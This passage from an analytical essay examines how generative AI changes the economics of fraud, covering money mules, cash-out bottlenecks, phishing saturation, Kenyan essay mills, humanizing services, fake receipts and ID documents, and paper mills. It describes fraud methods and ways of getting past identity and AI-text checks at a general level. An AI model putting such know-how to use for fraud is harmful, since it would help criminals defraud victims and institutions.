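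How long a brand lasts depends heavily on the police, who shut down Darkode while it was still a leading forum. The best test would compare markets that faced similar police pressure but differed in how much of the work AI could do. If the leading brands gained share mainly where AI could do most of the work, better policing or luck would be a less likely explanation for their gains.

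## The case that forgery was rarely the constraint

The arguments for small operators and for large organizations both depend on forgeries having been expensive enough to hold fraudsters back. Some researchers doubt this. They think fraudsters could already get a passable website, message or persona for very little, so generative AI supports the existing business models without restructuring them.

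### Start-ups without investors

Hughes and colleagues compare the groups that trade on underground forums to small technology start-ups. These groups adapt technology that companies and universities have developed and rarely invent their own. Most of their ingenuity goes into business models and organization. Website templates, code and fraud scripts already circulate among them, and sellers often give a script away once it stops working well.

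AI therefore competes with materials that are already cheap. If a scam company used the $200 replica investment site from Taobao on 100 victims, an AI that built the site for free would save only about $2 per victim. Hughes and colleagues add that a new tool can cost more to use than an old script that already fits the business.

Criminal groups also have little money for experiments. Like Reuter's illegal firms, they have to pay for anything new out of their own profits. They are trying to run a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", according to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. Hughes and colleagues conclude that many experiments fail before they grow and that disruptive innovations are extremely rare.

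Their theory draws on a framework that Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den* (2021), developed from case studies of cybercrime. It follows a new crime through six stages, which might look like this for a fake online shop:

| Stage | In a fake online shop |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | People are used to paying unfamiliar shops by card |
| Barriers to entry | The operator needs a website, product photos and some know-how |
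| Pathways to scale | The operator buys more advertising and opens more shops |
| Bottlenecks | Few payment accounts will accept the money |
| Absent or frustrated defenders | Banks and police are slow to act, or cannot reach the operator |
| Saturation | Rival fake shops compete for the same shoppers, who become wary |

Generative AI most clearly lowers the barriers to entry, but new operators can still get stuck at a bottleneck, such as cashing out or the dull logistical work that Hughes and colleagues emphasize.

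Hughes and colleagues studied underground forums and left out serious organized crime groups. A scam compound with hundreds of workers has far more money for experiments than a small operator, so their theory is less reliable for the largest operations.

### What a 90% saving is worth

How much AI lowers the cost of a fraud depends on the forgery's share of the total. Suppose, using invented figures, that a completed fraud costs $100, with $10 for the forged material, $30 for delivering the messages, $20 for working social media accounts, and $40 for cash-out. In a second $100 fraud, the forged material costs $60. If AI cuts the cost of forged material by 90%, the first fraud's total cost falls to $91 and the second's to $46.

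| | Forgery is $10 of $100 | Forgery is $60 of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forged material after the cut | $1 | $6 |
| Everything else | $90 | $40 |
| New total | $91 | $46 |
| Saving | 9% | 54% |

Cheaper forgery reduces a fraud's total cost only in proportion to forgery's share of that cost. If the share is 10%, even free forgeries would save only 10%. The handbag spammer whom Thomas and colleagues describe resembles this case, since he paid for accounts and connections but not for writing. An essay mill could save much more, because writing is most of what it sells. The claim that forgery was rarely the constraint is therefore much more plausible for scams than for the essay trade.

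A lower cost does not necessarily mean more fraud. Consider the first fraud again, and suppose that criminals can find only 1,000 bank accounts a month for cash-out, that each account is good for one fraud, and that each fraud brings in $100, which just covers its cost. If the forged material becomes $9 cheaper, each fraud would earn a $9 profit, so operators want to commit more of them. They cannot find more accounts, so they bid the price of an account up from $40 to $49. A fraud then costs $100 again, there are still 1,000 a month, and the account suppliers collect the entire saving.

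The same would happen in the second fraud if its cash-out accounts were equally scarce. A saving of $54 per fraud would raise the price of an account by $54 and leave the number of frauds unchanged.

In practice, the supply of accounts is probably not completely fixed, because more people should be willing to sell or lend theirs at a higher price. If each 10% rise in price brought in 5% more accounts, the rise from $40 to $49 would allow about 110 additional frauds a month. Operators could also use cheap messages to approach many more people and save the scarce accounts for those with the most money. A shortage of accounts therefore limits the number of completed frauds more than the amount stolen.

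### Money mules

The best-developed argument that cashing out is the bottleneck in fraud comes from research on stolen bank passwords. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Most banks refund the full loss. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any customer could pay herself, report a theft and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

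A thief gets around this with a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Many mules believe they have taken a real job, such as managing accounts for a foreign firm. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 by Western Union, in a transfer that cannot be reversed. Once the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses the $8,100 that the thief gained. Most mules handle only one transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 of them.

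Passwords were much easier to collect in bulk. Researchers who watched a single botnet, Torpig, found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, emptying all those accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. Florêncio and Herley argue that the supply of mules limits how many stolen passwords can be used, and they ask whether making passwords harder to steal would reduce the harm at all. If they are right, better phishing messages could yield more passwords but might not increase the harm.

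The figures are rough. Florêncio and Herley did not measure the supply of mules, and they say fraud detection inside banks could also be the bottleneck. They also note that criminals asked 5% of the account balance or less for bank credentials, which suggests that at least 95% of the value went to whoever could empty the account. But cheating among criminals also lowers these prices, as Florêncio and Herley's own work on markets for lemons implies, so the 95% figure probably overstates what cash-out was worth.

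According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and mid-size businesses, which had to bear their own losses. This is a fair objection to the idea that mules bear the losses, and Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to American consumers. It is weaker against the bottleneck argument, because thieves who steal from a business also need somewhere to send the money. In the five business thefts that Florêncio and Herley cite from Krebs's own reporting, banks blocked or reversed between about two-thirds and all of the money.

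The argument applies less well to scams in which victims send the money themselves. The guarantees that Florêncio and Herley quote cover unauthorized transfers, so a romance scammer may have less reason to fear a reversal, though he still needs an account that doesn't lead the police to him.

### Does cash-out get cheaper with size?

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that the cost of each account used to receive the proceeds of fraud does not fall as an operation grows. The paper, by fraud-prevention staff at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, studies people who use large numbers of fake accounts to exploit promotions or spend money from stolen cards. An operator can spread the cost of scripts and equipment over thousands of fake customers. But each bank card or merchant account that receives the money has to pass its own identity check,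 and each mule has to be recruited separately. The cost per receiving account can even rise as suitable identities run out.

He and Loh call the result the Fraudster's Trilemma. A group cannot at once operate at scale, keep its costs low and spread its cash-out over many accounts. They expect most groups to give up the last and send payments from many fake customers to a few recipients.

He and Loh tested a detection method based on this idea on two past incidents. In one, only 16% of the accounts flagged by a crude warning sign were fraudulent. When they looked for merchants with an unusual number of flagged customers, more than 91% of the accounts they identified were fraudulent, and they found over 99% of the known fraudsters. The payments had converged on a few recipients, as the trilemma predicts. But two incidents at one company cannot establish a general rule, and the test did not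 measure what a cash-out account costs. Fraudsters might also have reused the same merchants simply because nobody had stopped them yet.

If He and Loh are right, large organizations have no cost advantage in buying cash-out accounts, which weakens the case that AI will favor larger operations. Small operators gain little from this, because they need the same accounts.

### Running out of victims

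Fraud can also stop growing because victims become scarce. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, to fishing in waters open to everyone. The pool of money shrinks as more phishers exploit it, whereas in Catovic's free-entry model newcomers divide a fixed pool. Victims are likely to guard their remaining money more carefully, so each stolen dollar can put more than one dollar out of phishers' reach.

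In their model, *E* is the total effort of all phishers, measured in hours, and *H*(*E*) is the amount they can take year after year at that level of effort. *H* rises at first and then falls, because if phishers robbed everyone every day there would soon be nothing left to steal. Each hour costs a phisher *a*, which is mostly what he could have earned doing something else. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so, as in the free-entry model, they arrive until the average hour brings in only *a*. That happens when

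*H*(*E*) = *aE*.

Herley and Florêncio draw this curve without numbers. For illustration, suppose that *H*(*E*) = *E*(100 − *E*), with *E* in thousands of hours and *H* in thousands of dollars. The average hour then brings in 100 − *E* dollars.

| Cost per hour (*a*) | Hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 30,000 | $2.1 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million |
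| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |

When the cost of phishing falls from $40 to $20, phishers work a third more hours and steal a third less. Herley and Florêncio therefore argue that total revenue falls as phishing becomes easier. They read growing activity as a sign of failure, since phishers, like trawlers, work longer when the catch is poor. By the same reasoning, a surge in AI-written phishing could coincide with falling losses.

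The opposite happens when the cost falls from $70 to $50, because the market has not yet reached the peak of the curve. Newcomers decide whether to join based on what an average hour earns, so at a cost of $70 an hour they stop arriving well before the total peaks. Herley and Florêncio largely dismiss this possibility, arguing that newcomers keep arriving as long as more effort raises the total. They have better support in a survey estimate that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails. That left few people untouched, so mass phishing may well have been past its peak.

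Romance-baiting is more likely to be on the rising part of the curve, since scammers must pay for weeks or months of conversation with each victim. If AI made that conversation cheap, more scammers would enter and victims' total losses would rise. Losses would start to fall only if the market passed the curve's peak.

Herley and Florêncio also estimated what phishers earned. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million American internet users gave a password to a phishing site each year, and that half of these had an account compromised and lost $200 each. The total is $61 million a year, or about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in an underground market.

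The estimate uses a survey's median loss of $200 rather than its mean of $886, because a few exaggerated reports can inflate a mean. But some large losses are real, and using the median leaves them out of the total. Using the mean would raise the total to about $270 million, or $2,400 each, which is still a poor living.

People might keep phishing for so little because they have heard stories of easy money. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers profit from this by renting tools to beginners, who pay more for them than they will earn back. A growing trade in AI fraud kits could likewise reflect buyers' hopes more than their success.

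### If AI makes the other steps cheaper too

So far the argument has treated forgery as the only step that AI makes much cheaper. The $100 fraud leaves out long conversations, which take up most of the payroll in at least one compound. Suppose a romance scam costs $300, the original $100 plus $200 for months of chat. If AI cut the cost of the forged material and the chat by 90%, it would save $189, or 63%. Someone could therefore accept everything above about cost shares and still expect AI to transform this kind of fraud.

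Accounts may also become easier to obtain. Hughes and colleagues found forum users discussing faked images and video as a way to get past identity checks on social media sites. They also found more discussion in 2026 of phone farms, which are collections of real phones that fraudsters use to get around limits on how many accounts one device can run. Each additional phone costs money, so the limit on accounts may have partly shifted from software to hardware.

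Generative AI looks particularly likely to make mule recruitment easier. A mule who thinks he has a job has been fooled by a fake employer, and an LLM can write the advertisement, conduct the interview and answer his worried questions. Florêncio and Herley also relied on American banks making new customers appear in person with identification. Where a bank opens accounts online, a forged document and a faked video may be enough to open one.

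Cash-out can become easier without AI. A reporter for the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, visited more than a dozen loosely regulated shops that exchange cryptocurrency for cash and saw over $130,000 change hands. The operators rarely asked for identification. Asia Times describes Chinese-language laundering networks that advertise with customer ratings. Some use many mules, while others run their own systems for moving cryptocurrency. He and Loh concede that their trilemma weakens where it is easy to turn cryptocurrency into cash.

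When one input to fraud stops being scarce, fraud grows until another input runs short. Suppose criminals have 1,000 cash-out accounts, 1,500 working social media accounts and 4,000 people who would fall for the scam, and each fraud uses up one of each. They can complete 1,000 frauds. If the number of cash-out accounts doubles, they can complete 1,500 before they run out of social media accounts.

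This flexibility makes the bottleneck argument hard to disprove. Its supporters can say the bottleneck held if fraud stays level, or moved if fraud grows. To make the argument testable, they need to name the bottleneck in advance and track what criminals charge for that service. If cash-out is the constraint and only forgery has become cheaper, mules and launderers should charge more. If their fees fell while fraud grew, that would suggest cash-out had become easier too.

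### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could settle.

1. **How much of a fraud's cost can AI remove?** If it is only the price of a template, little should change. Both of the other views need AI to replace expensive work as well, such as conversation or coordination.
2. **Do the scarce steps cost less per fraud for a large operator?** Large organizations should pull ahead if they do. Small operators can compete if they can rent the same accounts and laundering at a similar price.
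3. **Do newcomers complete frauds or only attempt them?** A market has not decentralized if thousands of beginners send messages and a few established groups still collect nearly all the money.
4. **Do victims lose more in total?** Larger losses would count against the idea that forgery was never the constraint, unless some other step became cheaper at the same time. Level losses with more operators would point to saturation.
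5. **Do people who buy forgeries still need a seller?** All three views mostly take the seller's place in the market for granted. A customer with a chatbot may need a seller only for something that AI cannot provide, such as getting the forgery past a gatekeeper.

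## Do customers still need a seller? Essay mills, receipts and identity documents

Essay mills are the clearest case of customers who can now do without a seller. A student who ordered an essay wanted a text that would pass and a writer who would keep quiet about it. Students can now get the text from a chatbot, so they no longer need to rely on a writer's silence. Before ChatGPT, the trade was large, and students often reached the writer through several intermediaries.

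### Between the student and the writer

Many of the writers lived in Kenya. CBS News found that American students paid $20 to $50 a page for their work. One Kenyan in its report paid American websites for accounts that connected him with students. He passed the assignments on to other writers and made over $2,000 a month. Another writer, Teresios Bundi, earned $7 for his first assignment, a two-page essay that took him three hours, according to The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*. He later ran his own business, charged $40 to $70 a paper, and filled a rented house with desks and mattresses for the students he hired.

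*The 3 a.m. Phone Call* (Melia, Wahu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the work was divided, based on telephone surveys of Kenyan online workers in 2018 and again in February 2023. An account manager claimed orders on a writing platform and handed them to writers who had no account. Respondents guessed that about 68% of writers worked this way. Some accounts let the manager claim several orders at once, and the largest the researchers saw advertised for sale allowed 65. Managers tended to buy existing accounts on the black market and work under false identities, so they could lose their investment if the platform found out.

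Melia and colleagues call these teams virtual small firms and use Coase's theory to explain them. A manager with a stable team did not have to find and test a new writer for every order, and many orders arrived in the middle of the night in Kenya and were due a day or two later.

The websites discouraged writers from dealing directly with students. One writer told The World (2020) that anyone the platform caught doing so could expect to be fired. Good ratings also brought account holders more work. In Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023), a 22-year-old with three accounts reported earning $3,000 to $7,000 in a good month. By comparison, 80% of respondents in the 2023 survey earned roughly $150 to $380 a month from online writing. Much of the money in the trade therefore went to people who controlled access to customers, and that access loses its value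 once customers stop looking for a writer.

### Forty thousand writers

News reports usually put the number of essay writers in Nairobi at 40,000, but the evidence for this figure is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Kingori (2021), in *Kenya’s “Fake Essay” Writers and the Light they Shine*, gives "conservative estimates of over 40,000 known writers" and cites sources including a 2019 conference paper and Citizen Digital's *University students in Europe, US paying Kenyans to do their academic work*, a news story that repeats BBC figures on the size of the industry.

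Melia and colleagues' own estimates imply a lower number of essay writers. They estimate that about 36,500 Kenyans earned money from all kinds of online work in 2018, with a range of 25,000 to 53,700. Academic writers made up 40% of their respondents, which would mean about 14,600 essay writers nationwide. When the researchers asked workers to guess academic writers' share of online workers, the average answer was 66.5%. Even applying that share to the top of the range gives fewer than 36,000.

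The survey was not representative, and its estimate could be too low. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, notes that several people may work through one account and that some people conceal what they do. Broader definitions give far larger totals. A study reported by Nairobi Business Monthly counted 1.2 million Kenyan digital workers, including about 250,000 writers of online articles. Probably the most anyone can say about the essay writers is that there are tens of thousands at most.

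The estimate also shares a source with the best-known account of the trade's collapse, so the two are not independent, though the figure may still be correct. The 2019 conference paper lists Bundi Teresios as an author, and Melia and colleagues thank a research associate named Teresios Bundi. Both names apparently refer to the man whose career the New York Times followed.

### The orders stop

Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, with Edwin Okoth, reported on the collapse for the New York Times in September 2026. According to The Next Web's summary of their findings, the Nairobi trade has shrunk to almost nothing, and most of the remaining work is editing AI-written papers so they pass as human. Bundi, who estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 essays over 12 years, now works for a German development organization.

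Two specialists foresaw much of this in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (March 2023). Thomas Lancaster, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, expected quickly written, ordinary essays to lose their market and copy-editing to grow. Michael Draper, a Swansea law professor who helped draft England's ban on essay mills, thought the mills would use chatbots themselves and sell revision and fact-checking. Lancaster also suggested that some students would pay more for work they knew a human had written. He was right for a while, but the higher price for wholly human writing has evidently not kept many people employed.

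Demand for the writers' work was less steady than these forecasts suggested. In May 2023 one of them, Langat, told Context that his income had dropped sharply at the start of the year, then recovered because lecturers had learned to recognize AI text. An American student in the same article had gone back to human writers after a professor returned his ChatGPT essay. But writers later told People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, that clients sent fewer orders and then none. Models had improved in the meantime, and in August 2026 a committee at MIT found that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate courses.

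Website traffic data are consistent with this. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked 44 sites and found that visits from search engines surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* discusses figures collected by Joseph Thibault in which essay-mill traffic fell significantly but did not disappear, while traffic to AI writing services for students jumped.

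Visits may understate the loss of sales. PropellerAds, an advertising company, reports figures from the head of a search-marketing agency whose site sent students to essay sellers. The site received 418,441 clicks and 2,035 orders in 2022, then 402,723 clicks and only 287 orders in 2023. The share of clicks that led to an order fell from about one in 200 to about one in 1,400. These figures cover a single site and nobody has audited them, so they are only suggestive. If the same happened at other sites, students were still looking at essay mills in 2023 but had mostly stopped buying.

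The free-entry model helps explain why cheap production did not rescue essay sellers. With the same figures as before, a fall in the entry cost from $10,000 to $1,000 would raise the number of sellers from 80 to 980. But AI also gives students an alternative to buying essays. If that raised *z*, the pull of the alternatives, from 20 to 900, there would be only 100 sellers at the lower entry cost, and their total revenue would be $100,000 instead of the original $800,000.

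### Selling text that passes as human

The remaining sellers mostly help students get past university software that tries to detect machine-written text. The software has created a market for "humanizing", which means rewriting such text so that it seems to be a person's work.

Some of this work is still manual. Alphline, a Kenyan writer who started in 2021, told the New York Times that business was as good as ever. She drafts with AI and rewrites the drafts herself. Gizmodo's *Spare a Thought for the Kenyan Essay Writers* attributes such work partly to the arrival of relatively reliable detectors. The Next Web considers detectors unreliable and mentions one that flagged an article a Berkeley professor had written herself. Demand could be similar either way, because students pay for humanizing out of fear of being caught. Unreliable detectors might even attract honest students who fear a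 false accusation.

Alphline can succeed even as the trade around her collapses. AI writes the first draft, so she can complete more orders than before. If editing takes a third of the time that writing did, and orders fall by half, the trade needs only a sixth as much labor.

Software competes for the same customers. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, a legal study that surveyed the market in October 2023, found one essay service with a built-in humanizer for $3.99 a month. The price Bundi charged for one paper would cover ten months or more of that subscription. Another company offered a refund if a detector flagged its text. Most of these services were wrappers, websites that pass the customer's request to a model owned by a larger company. A wrapper is cheap to start but has little protection from competition, because students can often get the same result from the general-purpose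 model. The study predicted that essay mills and AI services would become hard to tell apart.

### Did students cheat less?

A shrinking market for bought essays doesn't show that students have become more honest, since they may be using chatbots instead. A chatbot costs little or nothing, answers at once, and removes the risk of dealing with a seller who knows the student cheated. Some mills have blackmailed their customers. *Who wrote this?* (Sweeney, 2023) describes a ghostwriter who complained to a British university that a student had not paid, and enclosed the invoice and the essay. The illegal firms Reuter described avoided hiring for a similar reason, because every employee was a possible informant.

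Cheaper and safer cheating should be more common, but the evidence is mixed. In a January 2023 survey of more than 1,000 American students by Study.com, an online learning company, 53% said they had used ChatGPT to write an essay, Context reports. Before ChatGPT, about one graduate in seven had paid someone else to do their work, according to BBC figures cited by Citizen Digital. The surveys asked different people different questions, and a company's poll can easily overstate a fashionable habit. Still, if only a third of those who reported using ChatGPT for an essay had cheated, the share would be about 18%, which is more than one in seven.

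Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed American high-school students about cheating before and after ChatGPT's release. The overall rate was already high and stayed about the same in 2023, which suggests that chatbots did not immediately lead honest students to cheat. But the comparison covers only the first months, and high-school students rarely bought essays, so AI would mostly have replaced copying from friends and websites rather than bought essays.

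University misconduct records show the change of supplier more clearly. At the University of New South Wales in Australia, proven cases of contract cheating, in which someone else does a student's work, fell 43%, from 232 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, while reports of unauthorized AI use rose 219%. Staff were presumably looking harder for AI by then, and it is always difficult to prove that a student bought an essay, so the figures don't measure the true amount of cheating. But detection alone is unlikely to explain why the two categories moved so far in opposite directions.

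Gecker (2025), in *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble*, reported that American educators saw take-home essays as becoming obsolete. This evidence comes from teachers' impressions rather than a survey, and colleges disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. On balance, many students switched from essay mills to AI, and the total amount of cheating at universities probably rose, with no good evidence that it fell.

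### Bans, payments and exams

Essay mills faced threats before ChatGPT. In 2019, PayPal announced that it would stop processing their payments. The Star (2020), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the decision affected thousands of writers, but that they moved to other payment services and business continued as usual.

The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* made it a crime in England to sell essays to students or advertise the service. Nobody had been prosecuted by March 2023, but that alone does not mean the law failed. *Judge contract cheating law ‘on culture change, not prosecutions’* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reported that the law's supporters expected few prosecutions and hoped instead to change how students saw the mills. Draper believed the law had deterred some mills.

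The government also wrote to internet companies asking them to remove the mills' advertisements, as Times Higher Education's *Internet firms told to remove adverts as England bans essay mills* reports. More than a year later, *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* still found a wide range of these advertisements in Meta's public ad archive.

The English ban poorly explains a worldwide decline. It covers students at English institutions, but Kenya's biggest market was the United States, where 17 states had laws against essay mills, many of them decades old. Traffic to the Spanish sites also fell. And a student persuaded by the law that buying essays was wrong would have had little reason to have a chatbot write them instead.

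Australia did more. Its higher education regulator has a budget for this work, and an arrangement with internet providers lets it block sites without going to court. In 2022 it blocked 40 sites that had been receiving about half a million visits a month. Many mills reportedly left or closed after Australia and Ireland passed their laws. Blocking may therefore have reduced sales in Australia before ChatGPT was released, although a blocked site can reappear under another address.

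Changes in teaching probably had some effect too. Some of the fall in Spanish traffic may reflect the end of the remote exams and assignments that had increased it. In a master's module at the University of York, Sweeney required students from 2020 to submit an outline for feedback and use only sources from the course. Tutors suspected that students had bought 10 to 15 of about 180 essays (5.5% to 8.3%) in both 2020 and 2021, and fewer in 2022. These are suspicions from one module, but the improvement came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it.

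AI fits the timing and reach of the collapse better than any of these other causes. The essay trade had survived the loss of PayPal and decades of US state laws against it, but it shrank in several countries at once when students got a free substitute.

### Could the ban reach a chatbot?

The English law might also apply to chatbots that replace essay mills. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* sets out the argument in detail. The Act defines a "relevant service" as completing all or part of an assignment for a student when nobody could reasonably consider the result the student's own work. This includes giving the student material prepared in connection with the assignment. A chatbot that receives an essay question and returns an essay seems to do that.

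The Act allows published educational material, such as a study guide. A chatbot's answer is different because the model writes it for one user and would produce another text if asked again. The Act also applies only to commercial services. A paid subscription is clearly commercial, and the study argues that a free version probably is too, since it forms part of a company's business. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the provider intended to help anyone cheat, a rule known as strict liability.

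The provider has a defense if it could not have known, even with reasonable care, that the student would use the material or had to do the work alone. A clause in the terms of service that forbids cheating is not enough by itself to establish this. A site that advertises essays to students would struggle to use this defense, but it seems to be the main obstacle to a case against a general chatbot, whose owner handles millions of requests and cannot easily tell a real assignment from a practice question.

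Other countries' laws differ mainly in what prosecutors must show about the provider's state of mind.

| Jurisdiction | What the provider must have known or intended | Enforcement described in the study |
|---|---|---|
| England | Nothing, but reasonable care is a defense | No prosecutions |
| Australia | Strict liability on whether the work is for an assessment | Website blocking and a court injunction |
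| New Zealand | Intent to give a student an unfair advantage | Apparently one case, in 2014 |
| Ireland | Intent to give an unfair advantage, when supplying assignments | The quality agency can prosecute |
| Austria | Knew, or could assume, that a student would submit the work | Ghostwriting agencies still in search results in 2023 |

Price could matter under a law like Austria's. Someone who charges a large sum for an essay can assume that the customer means to submit it. A company that charges almost nothing for an automated answer can more plausibly say that the customer wanted information. Cheap production would then weaken both the market for paid essays and the legal case against suppliers.

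A prosecution of a major AI company still seems unlikely. Most of these companies are American, the English offence has to take place in England or Wales, and blocking a general chatbot would affect everyone who uses it legitimately. The law is easier to use against the wrappers, through the advertising platforms, app stores and payment companies they depend on.

### Receipts

An employee who wants to claim expenses for a dinner that never happened can now make the receipt with an image generator. As with essays, the customer can produce the fake instead of buying it. But there was never much of a market for fake receipts, because dishonest employees could already alter a real receipt or fill in a blank one.

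The employee also has no difficulty delivering the forgery or collecting the money, because he submits the claim through the company's own system and his employer pays him in his own name. He needs none of the accounts, mules or launderers that constrain other frauds. But this arrangement also limits the fraud, because the employer knows who made each claim and can go back through the old ones.

The available figures come largely from companies that sell fraud detection. AppZen, which makes expense-auditing software, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-generated receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September, compared with none the year before. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that expense fraud has grown. If the company had found 1,000 false documents in both years, the 140 AI receipts in the second could have replaced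 140 that employees would otherwise have altered by hand. The increase could also reflect a new detector finding a type of forgery that the old one missed.

How far employees can fake receipts without a seller will depend on what the employer checks. A fake receipt may satisfy a manager who only looks at the image. It is much less useful when the company pays for meals with its own card and compares each claim with the bank's record, because faking a receipt doesn't add a payment to that record.

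### Identity documents

Customers still buy false identity documents from sellers. In February 2024 Joseph Cox of 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on OnlyFake, which sold pictures of passports and driving licenses for $15. He used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. OnlyFake claimed to make its pictures with neural networks, the technology behind generative AI. It had an interest in saying so, and the business would have worked much the same way with ordinary image-editing software.

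At $15, the documents were evidently cheap to produce, yet customers still paid someone else to make them. One reason is that an identity document has to pass a technical check, and a customer cannot judge in advance whether it will. A student can read an AI essay and roughly estimate its grade, whereas a person applying for an account may have only one attempt before the company blocks him.

A seller with many customers learns from their failures. Suppose, in an invented example, that it takes 50 rejected attempts at $20 each to produce a document that a particular company accepts. Someone working alone would spend $1,000, but a seller with 1,000 customers needs to recover only $1 from each. When the company changes its check, the seller can spread the cost of the next round of failures in the same way. This favors large sellers over small ones, at least until the large ones attract the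 police. It also explains why humanizing services, which also sell experience in getting past a check, can charge for something a chatbot almost provides.

The other reason is personal data. Some checks only examine the picture, while others compare the name, date of birth and document number with records held elsewhere. An image generator cannot add an invented person to a government register or give her a credit history. To pass these checks, the customer needs a real person's details, and usually has to buy them from someone who stole them or persuaded the owner to sell them.

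Scam compounds already pay $70 to $100 for each genuine identity they buy, several times the price of an OnlyFake picture. The comparison is rough because the two products do different jobs, but one would expect genuine identities to cost more if they are scarcer than convincing images. If they are scarcer, the bottleneck argument implies that even cheaper images would raise the price of a real person's identity, unless thieves could increase the supply just as fast.

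## Is the paper scarce, or its acceptance? Paper mills

Chatbots could replace essay mills because a university has to mark whatever its students hand in. But a journal can reject a paper, so a researcher who has a chatbot write one still has to get it published, and paper mills sell publication as well as text.

Paper mills' customers mostly work for institutions that count publications. Chinese hospitals often require doctors to publish before promoting them. After the Russian government set national publication targets in 2012, universities there began linking contracts and bonuses to papers in journals that appear in Scopus or Web of Science, two large databases of academic research. Under such rules, a manuscript is worth nothing unless a journal in those databases publishes it.

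### Selling places on a paper

*Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2021) is a study of International Publisher, a registered company with an office in Moscow. Its website lists forthcoming papers that still have room for authors. Customers choose the topic, their position in the author list, the journal's rank and the approximate publication date, but learn the journal's name only after paying. Places cost between €180 and €5,000, and being first author in a reputable journal costs the most.

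Abalkina found that the writing of many of these papers began only after the company had sold some of the authorship places. Job advertisements suggested that some of the writers were in Ukraine. The company could promise publication before anyone had written the paper, so it presumably had little trouble getting papers written.

The company often kept its promise. A reporter for The Insider, a Russian news site, documented a test purchase of an author's place on a paper about teaching entrepreneurship, which was later published in an education journal. The paper described a survey of students in Omsk, although none of its authors lived or worked in that region or specialized in education. Abalkina compared 1,009 of the company's offers with published papers by title, year, number of authors and the journal's country. She traced about 42% of the offers to published papers. The true share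 could be higher, because she left out doubtful matches.

The asking prices for roughly 2,000 papers totaled $6.5 million, or about $3,250 a paper. The ghostwriters' pay is unclear. If they earned $500 a paper, replacing them with free AI would have saved the company about 15% of its revenue.

Abalkina later worked with Reese Richardson and Spencer Hong of Northwestern University to collect more than 18,000 advertisements from seven such businesses in seven countries. The median price was $788 for first place on a journal article and $420 for fifth, according to Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article? $800, according to paper mills* (2026). All the authors share one manuscript, so buyers who pay more for first place are paying for credit, not extra writing. Indian firms asked only $60 to $140 for first place on some engineering conference papers, which also have to be written,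 so the text probably accounts for a small part of a journal article's price.

These are advertised prices, and nobody knows how many customers paid them. Prices also varied with the income of each business's target customers, which suggests that mills charge what people can afford rather than adding a margin to their costs. Richardson argued that generative AI had not reduced demand, even though it makes papers easier to write. He knows the trade well, but advertisements show only that the mills are still trying to sell.

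### Friendly editors and captured journals

International Publisher has described several ways of getting papers accepted. It claimed that it agreed publication dates with editors, and some of its offers listed the journal's editor as a co-author. It also claimed to own journals. For better journals, it said that an established researcher writes a paper with two or three author places left free, and that the researcher, the journal and the company split the money from selling them. These claims need independent evidence, because a company that sells guaranteed publication has a reason to exaggerate its connections.

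Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, looked for that support in the published literature. They studied PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. They tested whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more of the retracted articles than chance would explain.

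If a journal later retracted 0.3% of the articles it published in a given year, an editor who accepted 100 of them would be expected to have 0.3 retractions by chance, so five would be very suspicious. The test combined these expected numbers across years, and the researchers adjusted for the few editors among thousands who would look suspicious through bad luck. They ran the same test on articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems in published research. They also looked for people whose own papers went to the flagged editors unusually often.

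The 45 flagged editors made up 0.25% of PLOS ONE's editors but handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. That means PLOS ONE has retracted about 6% of the articles they handled, compared with less than 0.2% of those handled by other editors.

Some of this gap comes from the method. The researchers picked out editors partly for their retractions, so the group was bound to have many. A journal that finds one bad paper may also recheck everything else that editor accepted, while similar papers under other editors go unnoticed.

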